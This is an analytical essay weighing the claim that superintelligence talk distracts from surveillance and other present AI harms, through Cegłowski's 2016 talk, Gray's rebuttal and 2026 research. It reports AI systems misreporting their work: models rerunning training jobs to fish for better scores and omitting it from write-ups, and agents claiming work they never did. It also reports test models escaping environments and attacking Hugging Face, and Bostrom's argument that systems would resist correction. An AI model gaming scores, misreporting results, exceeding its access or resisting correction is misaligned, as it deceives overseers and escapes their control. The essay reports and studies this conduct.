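# Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from surveillance and other present harms of AI

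## Who says superintelligence is a distraction, and from what

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of catastrophe from future artificial intelligence (AI) takes attention or resources away from the harm AI already does. It is usually directed at talk of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Critics have made the argument since at least 2016, some concerned mainly about surveillance and others about discrimination or weapons. It became prominent again in 2023 and in September 2026, by which time the heads of several leading AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophe.

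### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, so it falls short of superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use the term only for extinction, because that is what people arguing about AI mostly mean by it, but they note that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. Ord's wider definition complicates the debate, because a state that watched its people so closely that nobody could ever overthrow it would be an existential catastrophe that grew out of a present harm.

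Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as surveillance, privacy violations, discrimination and job loss. Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of data about people, by states or companies, to watch, predict or influence them. In the Noema magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie give the example of facial recognition, whose users can track individuals and limit basic freedoms.

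In an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump directed US federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their name for all AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order left the existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for the time being, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The official usage would include software as simple as a spam filter. The debate over distraction concerns Bostrom's older sense of the word, a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

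Bostrom set out the case for worrying about such a machine in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He argues that once machines are as good as people at designing AI, they can improve their own design, and each improvement makes them better at finding the next. This recursive self-improvement, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965, could take a system from human level to far beyond it in a short time. The resulting system's goals might not match people's, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis) and people are bad at stating exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with King Midas, who got just what he asked for and then could not eat. Whatever its final goal, a system would be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing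 anyone from changing the goal. Resisting correction would therefore help a system achieve a badly chosen goal, and a superintelligent one would probably succeed in resisting. Bostrom concluded that people should work out how to control such a machine before anybody builds it.

The researchers, funders and writers who share this concern loosely make up the AI safety community. Its best-known member is now Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with present harms, accountability and who holds power over the technology. Timnit Gebru, the most prominent of them in this dispute, co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020. According to Time, she lost the job after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models, the kind of system behind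 today's chatbots, though Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The distraction argument is largely a complaint by people in AI ethics about people in AI safety, but its fullest early statement came from someone who belonged to neither group.

### Cegłowski's talk

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. Much of the text, which is on the site Idle Words, is comedy. Cegłowski lists six premises that Bostrom's argument needs, beginning with the fact that thinking minds exist, and attacks the assumptions about intelligence behind them. The talk then discusses how belief in superintelligence affects the believers and their industry, including the appetite for data that Cegłowski thinks it encourages. That December the blog Boing Boing recommended the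 talk as an "expert puncturing" of AI alarmism.

Cegłowski makes the charge of distraction only near the end. He says the pressing ethical questions in machine learning are how people can use it to exploit others, how careless designers can introduce immoral behaviour into automated systems, and how the technology changes power relations. He also says that surveillance has become an ordinary part of life, and that the industry has created "a very powerful system of social control" whose operators are distracted by "a crazy idea".

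Cegłowski says the people in charge of the technology industry are distracted, and he addresses developers who might do better. He says little about distracted voters, journalists or legislators, who are the main worry in most later versions of the argument. Evidence that the public can worry about extinction and privacy at the same time would barely affect his original version, because it wouldn't show what occupies the people who run a data-collecting company.

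Cegłowski opens and closes the talk with a story about the atomic bomb. In 1945, he recalls, someone thought that the first test might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen nuclei into magnesium, which would release energy and possibly sustain the reaction. The physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. Cegłowski suggests that people who worry about superintelligence while their own companies deploy machine learning are like physicists who thought only about the atmosphere and forgot that they were also making nuclear weapons.

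Cegłowski calls the question about the atmosphere "a legitimate concern", and somebody did have to answer it, so he can object only to the proportion of effort spent on superintelligence. The cases also differ, as he points out at the start of the talk. The physicists could trust their answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for machine minds, and Cegłowski later likens present knowledge of the mind to alchemy. One could infer from this ignorance that speculating about superintelligence is idle, or just as well that nobody is yet entitled to dismiss it.

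### The charge from 2016 to 2026

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, complained in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was drawing attention away from discrimination by systems already in use. That October, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar argument in 2021. Dihal (2020) took a milder view in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Dihal thought that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about algorithmic injustice, but agreed that a few brilliant people should work on superintelligence, stressing "a few".

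In 2023 the warnings reached governments. Hundreds of researchers, investors and academics, and the chief executives of the major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. O'Shaughnessy (2023) recorded that by September the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company heads, and President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. The subject had also come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council.

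Cegłowski had worried about what preoccupied engineers and executives, but by 2023 the critics were worried about what preoccupied lawmakers. Swoboda and colleagues collect several of their statements from that year. An editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment in AI, weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Gebru saw such talk as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on misinformation, biased data and the erosion of privacy.

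Critics continued to make the charge in the quieter years that followed. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but wants the debate to move away from AGI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complained of technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of using fear as a distraction, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

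Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the wave of September 2026. Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, date the resignation to Tuesday 8 September, and Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, gives the same day for the warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates the announcement to the Monday. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time senior people still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend),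 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

Nolan describes incidents before Coxon's post in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which gave suspicious readers an obvious alternative explanation for dramatic claims about how powerful the companies' products were. Within a week of Coxon's post, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX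 were all urging a slowdown. Lennard (2026) noted this with some scorn in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

Lennard's article appeared on 14 September, the same day as Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The magazine Jacobin followed with *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow about AI weapons, and four days later with Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). Gebru returned to the subject on 1 October in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), and spoke of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

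The critics agree that present harms are being neglected, but over ten years they have named different ones. Cegłowski was concerned above all with surveillance. Kaltheuner listed privacy alongside misinformation and bias. Lennard's leading examples are data centres and machines of war. Ball lists fraud, the generation of child sexual abuse images, copyright violation and deepfakes, but not surveillance. Anyone testing the argument has to specify which harm they mean, because talk of extinction might crowd out reporting on copyright without affecting concern about surveillance.

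The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify as either a present harm of AI or a sign of the risks of superintelligence. Marks cited models' escapes from their test environments in support of the warning about extinction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport instead treats the attack as an example of the near-term damage that reckless companies do while pursuing a machine they can't build. This disagreement could not have arisen in 2016, because the machines Bostrom described were only hypothetical then, while surveillance was already happening.

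### Three questions that the debate runs together

Cegłowski's talk moves from the nature of intelligence to the character of people who believe in superintelligence, and then to surveillance. He answers three separate questions, though a listener could easily take the whole for a single argument. The first is whether superintelligence is plausible, which depends on facts about minds and machines. The second is whether the people who warn of it are credible, which depends on their motives, financial interests and record of judgement. The third is whether talking about it harms work on present problems, which depends on facts about attention, budgets and laws. Most of those facts would be the same whether or not anyone could ever build a superintelligence.

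Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms is a separate question from whether superintelligence is coming. Even if it is ten years away, talk of it might leave a privacy regulator short of staff. If it is impossible, talk of it might still get legislators interested in AI for the first time, and some of that interest might extend to facial recognition. Nor does the sincerity of an executive or researcher determine whether their warnings are true.

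Several of the critics answer the questions separately. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger are acting in good faith but thinks Hubinger's 10% figure has no basis. Lennard declines to guess what the chief executives believe, arguing that the talk is convenient for them either way. Newport denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can create superintelligence but accepts that their belief in it is largely genuine. For Newport, the harm comes from the experiments that belief leads them to run. This complaint is not really about distraction, though it often appears alongside the distraction argument.

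The clearest sign that the questions are distinct is Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and they are not neutral judges of whether the argument succeeds. But their premises concern hype and investment, executives' influence over policy, how companies frame public discussion, and which subjects political leaders choose for legislation. None concerns whether superintelligence is possible or whether anyone is sincere. A reader could accept them all and still find Bostrom's book convincing, and even a reader who agrees with Cegłowski would need evidence for each.

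## Are the assumptions about intelligence weak?

Cegłowski says Bostrom's argument needs six premises, and he finds several of them easy to accept. First, thinking minds exist. Second, they arise from ordinary physics, so in principle someone could copy a brain and run it on electronic components. Third, many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law stops intelligence at the human level. Fourth, computer hardware can still become several orders of magnitude smaller and faster. Fifth, an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself. Sixth, it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals. If all six hold, recursive self-improvement would take a machine from human level up to some natural limit.

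Matthew Gray answered the talk point by point in January 2017, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the AI safety community. Gray thought Cegłowski had laid out the argument well, apart from some minor misstatements. One concerned the last premise. Bostrom holds that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful step towards many different goals, not that every intelligent machine will want to improve itself.

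This correction matters because a single machine with no drive to improve itself would refute the claim that all machines have one, but not Bostrom's actual claim. Such a drive may not even be necessary, because AI companies now direct their models to help build better models.

Cegłowski's list also omits two premises that Bostrom's argument needs. One is that a superintelligent machine's goals might be bad for people, and the other is that its intelligence would give it the power to pursue those goals against resistance. Cegłowski includes both when he tells the story of the runaway machine, and several of his eleven objections are to these two premises. He hardly disputes the premises about physics and hardware.

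### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of how people behave, fluency in language or accurate prediction. He particularly distrusts the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a machine with enough of it could simulate any lesser mind. If people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, they don't know whether it is a quantity that anything could maximise. Human intelligence might be a compromise, and a much cleverer mind might despair or spend its time in contemplation.

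Gray admits that the terms are vague but denies that Bostrom switches between meanings during the argument. He says that replacing "general intelligence" with a plain description changes little. People with more working memory do better at almost all demanding mental tasks. The abilities that let people build submarines and particle accelerators must have evolved for other purposes, since the brain has no separate module for marine engineering.

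Gray's examples show that some abilities are very general, but not that all the important abilities rise together. The AI of late 2026 suggests that they don't. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), published the same month, described OpenAI's tests of its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents did well at monitoring the training of new models but failed 75% of complex tasks in coding for inference, the running of a finished model. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political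 scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* recounts the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI, meaning a system that far exceeds people in some applications and falls far below them in others. Present systems look more like savants, which supports Cegłowski's doubt that intelligence is one quantity. His suggestion that the human level might be a natural compromise has held up less well, because in mathematics, at least, machines have surpassed nearly everyone without any sign of paralysis.

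This unevenness supports the sceptics' case less than they might hope. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to excel in virtually all domains, but a machine might not need that breadth to cause a catastrophe. A system that was superb at writing software and breaking into computers could do enormous damage even if it remained a poor judge of research questions in political science.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It began as a marketing term in a grant proposal, and it now covers protein models, chess programs, translation software and systems that supposedly identify criminals from photographs. Her argument is a good reason to distrust any sentence that begins "AI will". It is a much weaker objection to a claim about one system, such as Claude, because people can measure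 that system's abilities without settling what "AI" means.

### Whether a machine can improve itself

A sudden take-off requires some feature of an AI that it can improve again and again. Cegłowski suspects that artificial minds will be too interconnected for this, as human brains are. He can't become the greatest neurosurgeon in history by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, because he can't isolate that part. His objection from "actual AI" supports this with the state of the field in 2016, when success was coming from enormous amounts of data and relatively simple neural networks. The trained networks were opaque, with no obvious place to tweak them.

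Gray replies that machines and people might differ in this respect. Someone who discovers a better way to build neurons can't install them in their own head, but a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can patch itself and restart, or copy its code to make a "child". Better hardware would let it tackle larger problems, and a better learning algorithm would help it with every new subject. Gray is more cautious about the AI of the day. He grants that Cegłowski may be right, and says only that people can usefully start on an important problem before it is close.

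Ten years later, models are still opaque networks that have learned from vast quantities of data. Developers make the next model better by changing the software, the data and the training methods, not by operating on the part of a model that does research, and AI can do a growing share of that work. By June, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code, according to Stan (2026), *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. Anthropic's engineers were each shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In September, ABC News reported Anthropic's statement that Claude was helping to build its next version (*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). OpenAI announced that month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern", a system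 able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The brain-surgery objection is therefore wrong about how self-improvement would have to work, but this doesn't show that runaway self-improvement has begun. Code is an input to research, and a company can write eight times as much of it without making discoveries eight times as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many other bottlenecks. Its staff still set the priorities and judge the results. According to Udinmwen's account of the November figures, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. "We are not there yet", Anthropic said in June about full recursive self-improvement.

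*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its model, and more computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had dismissed promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

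Two papers make a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's model and found nearly all the same faults, so the result probably isn't specific to one system.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a task closer to the self-improvement that Bostrom had in mind. They asked two models to invent a new technique for training AI, and compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying older methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Newer models had probably seen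 the paper on the human method during training, but still failed to match its results. This suggests that models struggle to carry out good ideas as well as to come up with them.

The third experiment went beyond AI research. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 papers following up on work by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set.

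None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026, and performance is rising fast. Owen and Bye thought that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. Hall and Myers mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. These analyses are hard to reconcile with the experiments without knowing how each defines good judgement in research. On present evidence, AI speeds up AI research a good deal but can't yet take it over, and nobody has observed the runaway improvement that Bostrom's scenario depends on.

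Another reason Cegłowski expects a slow start is that intelligent creatures need a childhood, which among animals gets longer as intelligence increases. He argues that an AI would have to learn from people at human speed, so its makers might have to look after it for decades. Gray answers by comparing one doctor's experience with that of Britain's National Health Service. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years handles 100,000 visits. The NHS handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a machine that learned from a single year of its records would have about fifty thousand years of medical experience.

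Gray has proved broadly right about learning. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, gives a timeline from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code in 2023 to agents that worked alone for hours in 2026. The models didn't need a childhood of decades because they could learn from what people had already written. Cegłowski's point still has some force where no records exist and someone has to wait for real-world results, as in a drug trial.

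### What a superintelligent machine would want

The usual illustration of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is an imaginary machine that runs a paper clip factory, becomes superintelligent and turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Cegłowski rejects the thesis. He says that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that such a machine would be more likely to write poems about paper clips. He adds that an AI might be as unambitious as his former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his time lying around playing World of Warcraft.

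According to Gray, Cegłowski confuses complicated plans with complicated goals. A corporation that tries only to maximise its value has a simple goal but a very elaborate organisation. A machine that ranks plans by how many paper clips they will produce will choose a factory over a poem, however well a person argues for the poem. Complex goals wouldn't be much more reassuring, since they could still be unkind. Gray accepts Cegłowski's roommate as evidence that intelligent beings don't have to maximise anything, and he would like engineers to build machines with limited tasks. But he doubts they will do so by default, because companies profit from systems that solve more problems, not from ones that only play games.

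Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts is less sure of that. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that perfect maximisation is computationally impossible, so real systems pursue goals to varying degrees, with the thermostat at the low end. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways, and buyers of AI might have the same preference. Machines whose goals concern only the near future would have little reason to take over the world. Grace also doubts that a small error in a machine's values must be disastrous. An image model trained on photographs hardly ever leaves the nose out of a face, though a child drawing from memory might, and a machine that learned human values from examples might be as reliable as the image model.

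Experiments from 2026 give some support to each of them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped with more than half their model budget unspent and hours left, although their papers didn't meet the agents' own standard. A maximiser would have kept working, so in this respect the agents were more like Cegłowski's roommate than the paper clip machine.

Yet when the models in Owen and Bye's experiment couldn't find a better technique, they reran almost identical training jobs until one scored higher by chance. Their working notes show that they had recognised the effect, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the measured score without achieving what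 the score is supposed to measure, but they can't say how far it was deliberate. In Welleck's study, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted its records.

These offences are small and don't show a machine with a plan of its own, but they do show capable systems pursuing something other than what their users asked for, the pattern Bostrom feared at a much larger scale. Training can reduce this behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that teaching older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training them directly on cases like the test improved their scores but not their results in separate audits.

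The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so these results can't settle it, but they do weaken Cegłowski's alternative. A model clever enough to design a training method may still misreport whether the method worked, and where models' conduct improved, it was because people had trained for it.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Cegłowski argues that a superintelligent machine might be unable to control people, especially if it had no body and had to rely on persuasion. Stephen Hawking, he says, could model his cat's behaviour in great detail and still not persuade it to get into its carrier. Einstein, who was burly, would have had to use force, and even that might have failed. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers who tried to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s and were defeated when the birds scattered.

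Gray doesn't think a superintelligence would need a body. With an internet connection, it could trade shares, hire people, rent computers and copy itself onto them. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and can be open to a job offer or a threat. As for the emus, he thinks repeated encounters favour whichever side learns faster. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

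The part of the objection about bodies is out of date, because the models that attacked Hugging Face needed only computers and a network. The broader claim, that being intelligent is different from being powerful, has stronger defenders than Cegłowski. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* uses the example of Donald Trump, whose power comes from an office that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, not from exceptional reasoning ability. Authority and trust get large numbers of people to cooperate, and private scheming cannot easily replace that cooperation.

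Cegłowski uses Gilligan's Island, a television comedy about castaways, to suggest that intelligence belongs to a civilisation as much as to any individual mind. One castaway is a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Cegłowski adds that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were left on a desert island.

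Grace argues that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American inherits the discoveries and institutions of everyone in between. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society, and what it could accomplish would depend on whether people gave it money, rights and access. Even so, Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another.

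Gray also gives this answer to the Gilligan's Island argument. He imagines a server farm with an Einstein on every circuit board, each able to pass on whatever it learns at once. A reader of *the mistake of conflating intelligence* similarly replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. Copying an AI is certainly easy, but it is much less clear whether a thousand copies amount to a civilisation. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to other AI reviewers for dozens of rounds. The reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A larger group of the same models might have done no better, although nobody has tested Gray's version at anything near full scale.

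### Slavic pessimism

Cegłowski calls one of his objections the argument from Slavic pessimism: "We can't build anything right." It doesn't dispute any of the premises. He argues that if engineers can't make a secure webcam, they won't write a perfect moral code for a machine that rewrites itself thousands of times, especially if they get only one attempt. He cites Ethereum, a project for putting contracts into software, where somebody exploited a design flaw to take tens of millions of dollars.

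This is a peculiar objection to worrying about superintelligence because, if true, it makes the danger worse. Incompetence would protect people only if it stopped anyone from building the machine, and it has not stopped insecure webcams from being sold everywhere. Cegłowski has refuted only a particular remedy, the flawless moral code. Gray agrees, calling the argument a good reason not to attempt one. He favours designs that can tolerate mistakes, such as machines that have limited tasks and small side effects and accept correction from their operators.

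Nothing recorded in 2026 makes the pessimism look excessive. The attack on Hugging Face happened while companies were testing their models, when they had strong reasons to be careful. This argument has probably held up better than Cegłowski's others about intelligence, and a supporter of Bostrom could adopt it unchanged.

### Too early, and impossible to test

Cegłowski calls the study of AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is enjoyable and interesting but can't be tested by experiment with current technology. People can build elaborate theories from first principles and never find out that they are wrong. He also thinks the subject is premature. Seventeenth-century alchemists were diligent experimenters who asked good questions, but their instruments weren't precise enough to show that matter keeps its mass through a reaction. They made mercury central to their system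 because it was the only liquid metal. He says people who study the mind today have similar clues and can't yet tell which ones will mislead them. They don't even know how to frame a scientific question about consciousness.

Gray concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions is "a huge problem". MIRI tried to reduce it by stating ideas precisely enough for others to find the errors. He adds that failed experiments do more harm as the stakes rise. Anyone can test a sandcastle by building it, but a bad aeroplane may kill its pilot, and a mistake with an existential risk would leave nobody to learn from it. He rejects the charge that talk of superintelligence is premature, because consciousness and problem-solving seem to be separate mysteries, so a machine could become very capable before anyone understood consciousness.

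The comparison with string theory was fair in 2016 but is now mostly out of date. Researchers can watch a model misreport its results, change how they train it and see whether its behaviour improves. They can also test whether AI can do AI research, and so far the results have been less dramatic than many people predicted. They still can't test how a system far beyond human ability would behave, because no such system exists and a weaker one may be a poor guide to it.

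Cegłowski's comparison with the alchemists fits AI better than he intended. The alchemists produced real compounds without a theory of chemistry, and, as he mentions, mercury was poisoning them in the meantime. Engineers have likewise built systems that solve famous problems in mathematics without first acquiring a theory of mind. Nobody understands intelligence very well yet, but because engineers can build these systems anyway, that is no longer a convincing reason to wait before studying their dangers.

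Gray ends with five beliefs that he calls cruxes. If he gave up any one of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski.

1. A mind's values are independent of its abilities, so it can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
3. Computational ability helps a system to improve itself, in a feedback loop that could double its ability in something closer to weeks than years.
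4. Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that more or less maximise the objective they receive.
5. Empathy and moral restraint depend partly on special features of the human brain, so a general problem-solver without them would be simpler to build than one with them.

The belief about economic incentives has held up well on autonomy, though agents that leave half their budget unspent are hardly maximisers. The belief about empathy looks weaker than it did in 2017. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of moral reasoning, and the Claude experiments suggest that engineers can get models to act on some of it. The belief in doubling within weeks is the boldest of the five and has the least support. A loop that takes years could still end in superintelligence, but governments and companies would have time to notice and respond, which would remove much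 of the case for an uncontrollable runaway.

### The case that nothing has happened yet

At the end of 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis bluntly attacked Bostrom's argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025). He looks for three things the argument requires: sustained recursive self-improvement, strategic awareness in machines, and a lethal misalignment of goals that nobody can correct. He finds none of them, sixty years after I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion, and concludes that the idea serves mainly to distract people from surveillance and the concentration of economic power.

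Some of his evidence is good. People, not models, came up with every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. Owen and Bye's results suggest that models were still bad at inventing training methods almost a year later.

El Louadi's statistics are much weaker. He observes that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. But the best models had few marks left to gain. His graph of steady progress has a more basic flaw, because it shows predicted rather than measured performance. He calculated the predictions from the growth in computing power used for training, with a formula from 2020, so the line would have stayed smooth even if AI had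 started to improve itself.

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weaker evidence than El Louadi supposes. Good expected the explosion to begin when a machine became better than people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close. Steady progress could still carry one past that point. El Louadi partly admits this when he says that his data don't rule out a later acceleration, yet he calls his verdict "unambiguous". His paper reasonably describes what nobody had seen by 2025, but it can't support a low probability of a later explosion. Parts of it are already out of date because of the spread of AI through the laboratories in 2026.

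### AI as a normal technology

Sceptics have a better argument that doesn't rely on AI remaining weak. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people adapted. They argue that new methods have to become useful products, and then organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. Each of these stages can only happen so fast. They describe this as the median outcome and say they can't be certain of it.

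Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the word conflates capability, meaning what a system can do, with power. On its account, people owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, so people with good AI tools would be formidable too. They could use many methods besides alignment to keep control, such as auditing, monitoring and strict limits on what each system may access. In a related point about competition, Grace had argued that machines should be compared with people who have the latest machines. For example, people became much better at making pictures quickly between 2015 and 2022 because they had acquired AI art programs.

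This is a serious correction to Bostrom, and it explains why a very clever program might change little for years. It is less reassuring about control, because if power comes from tools, a machine with tools has some power, and how much depends on what people let it use. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents money, computers and the open web because the agents would have been useless without them. Companies that want the benefits of AI have the same reason to give it such access.

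*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that the essay's account of how people and machines would divide their work isn't meant to cover superintelligent AI. The essay describes a world in which advanced systems remain under human control, but doesn't prove that they must. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as a long causal chain between capability and social effect, in which risks appear when somebody deploys a system. The Hugging Face attack took place during testing, so at least one kind of harm can skip much of that chain.

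By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had moved closer to the people they were criticising. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want to measure progress towards it. They still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery without shortening the years of clinical trials. They also ask whether testing could become faster.

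They also see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where a computer can check success, and open-ended ones. The Riemann proof is verifiable because Alpöge released it in a language that lets software check every step, while the two rejected research papers were open-ended work. This distinction explains the evidence of 2026 better than simply saying that AI is or isn't intelligent. It also shows which part of self-improvement is uncertain, since choosing what to investigate and recognising a dead end are open-ended skills. It is unclear whether the chasm is growing, because the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues measured it only once, on two papers.

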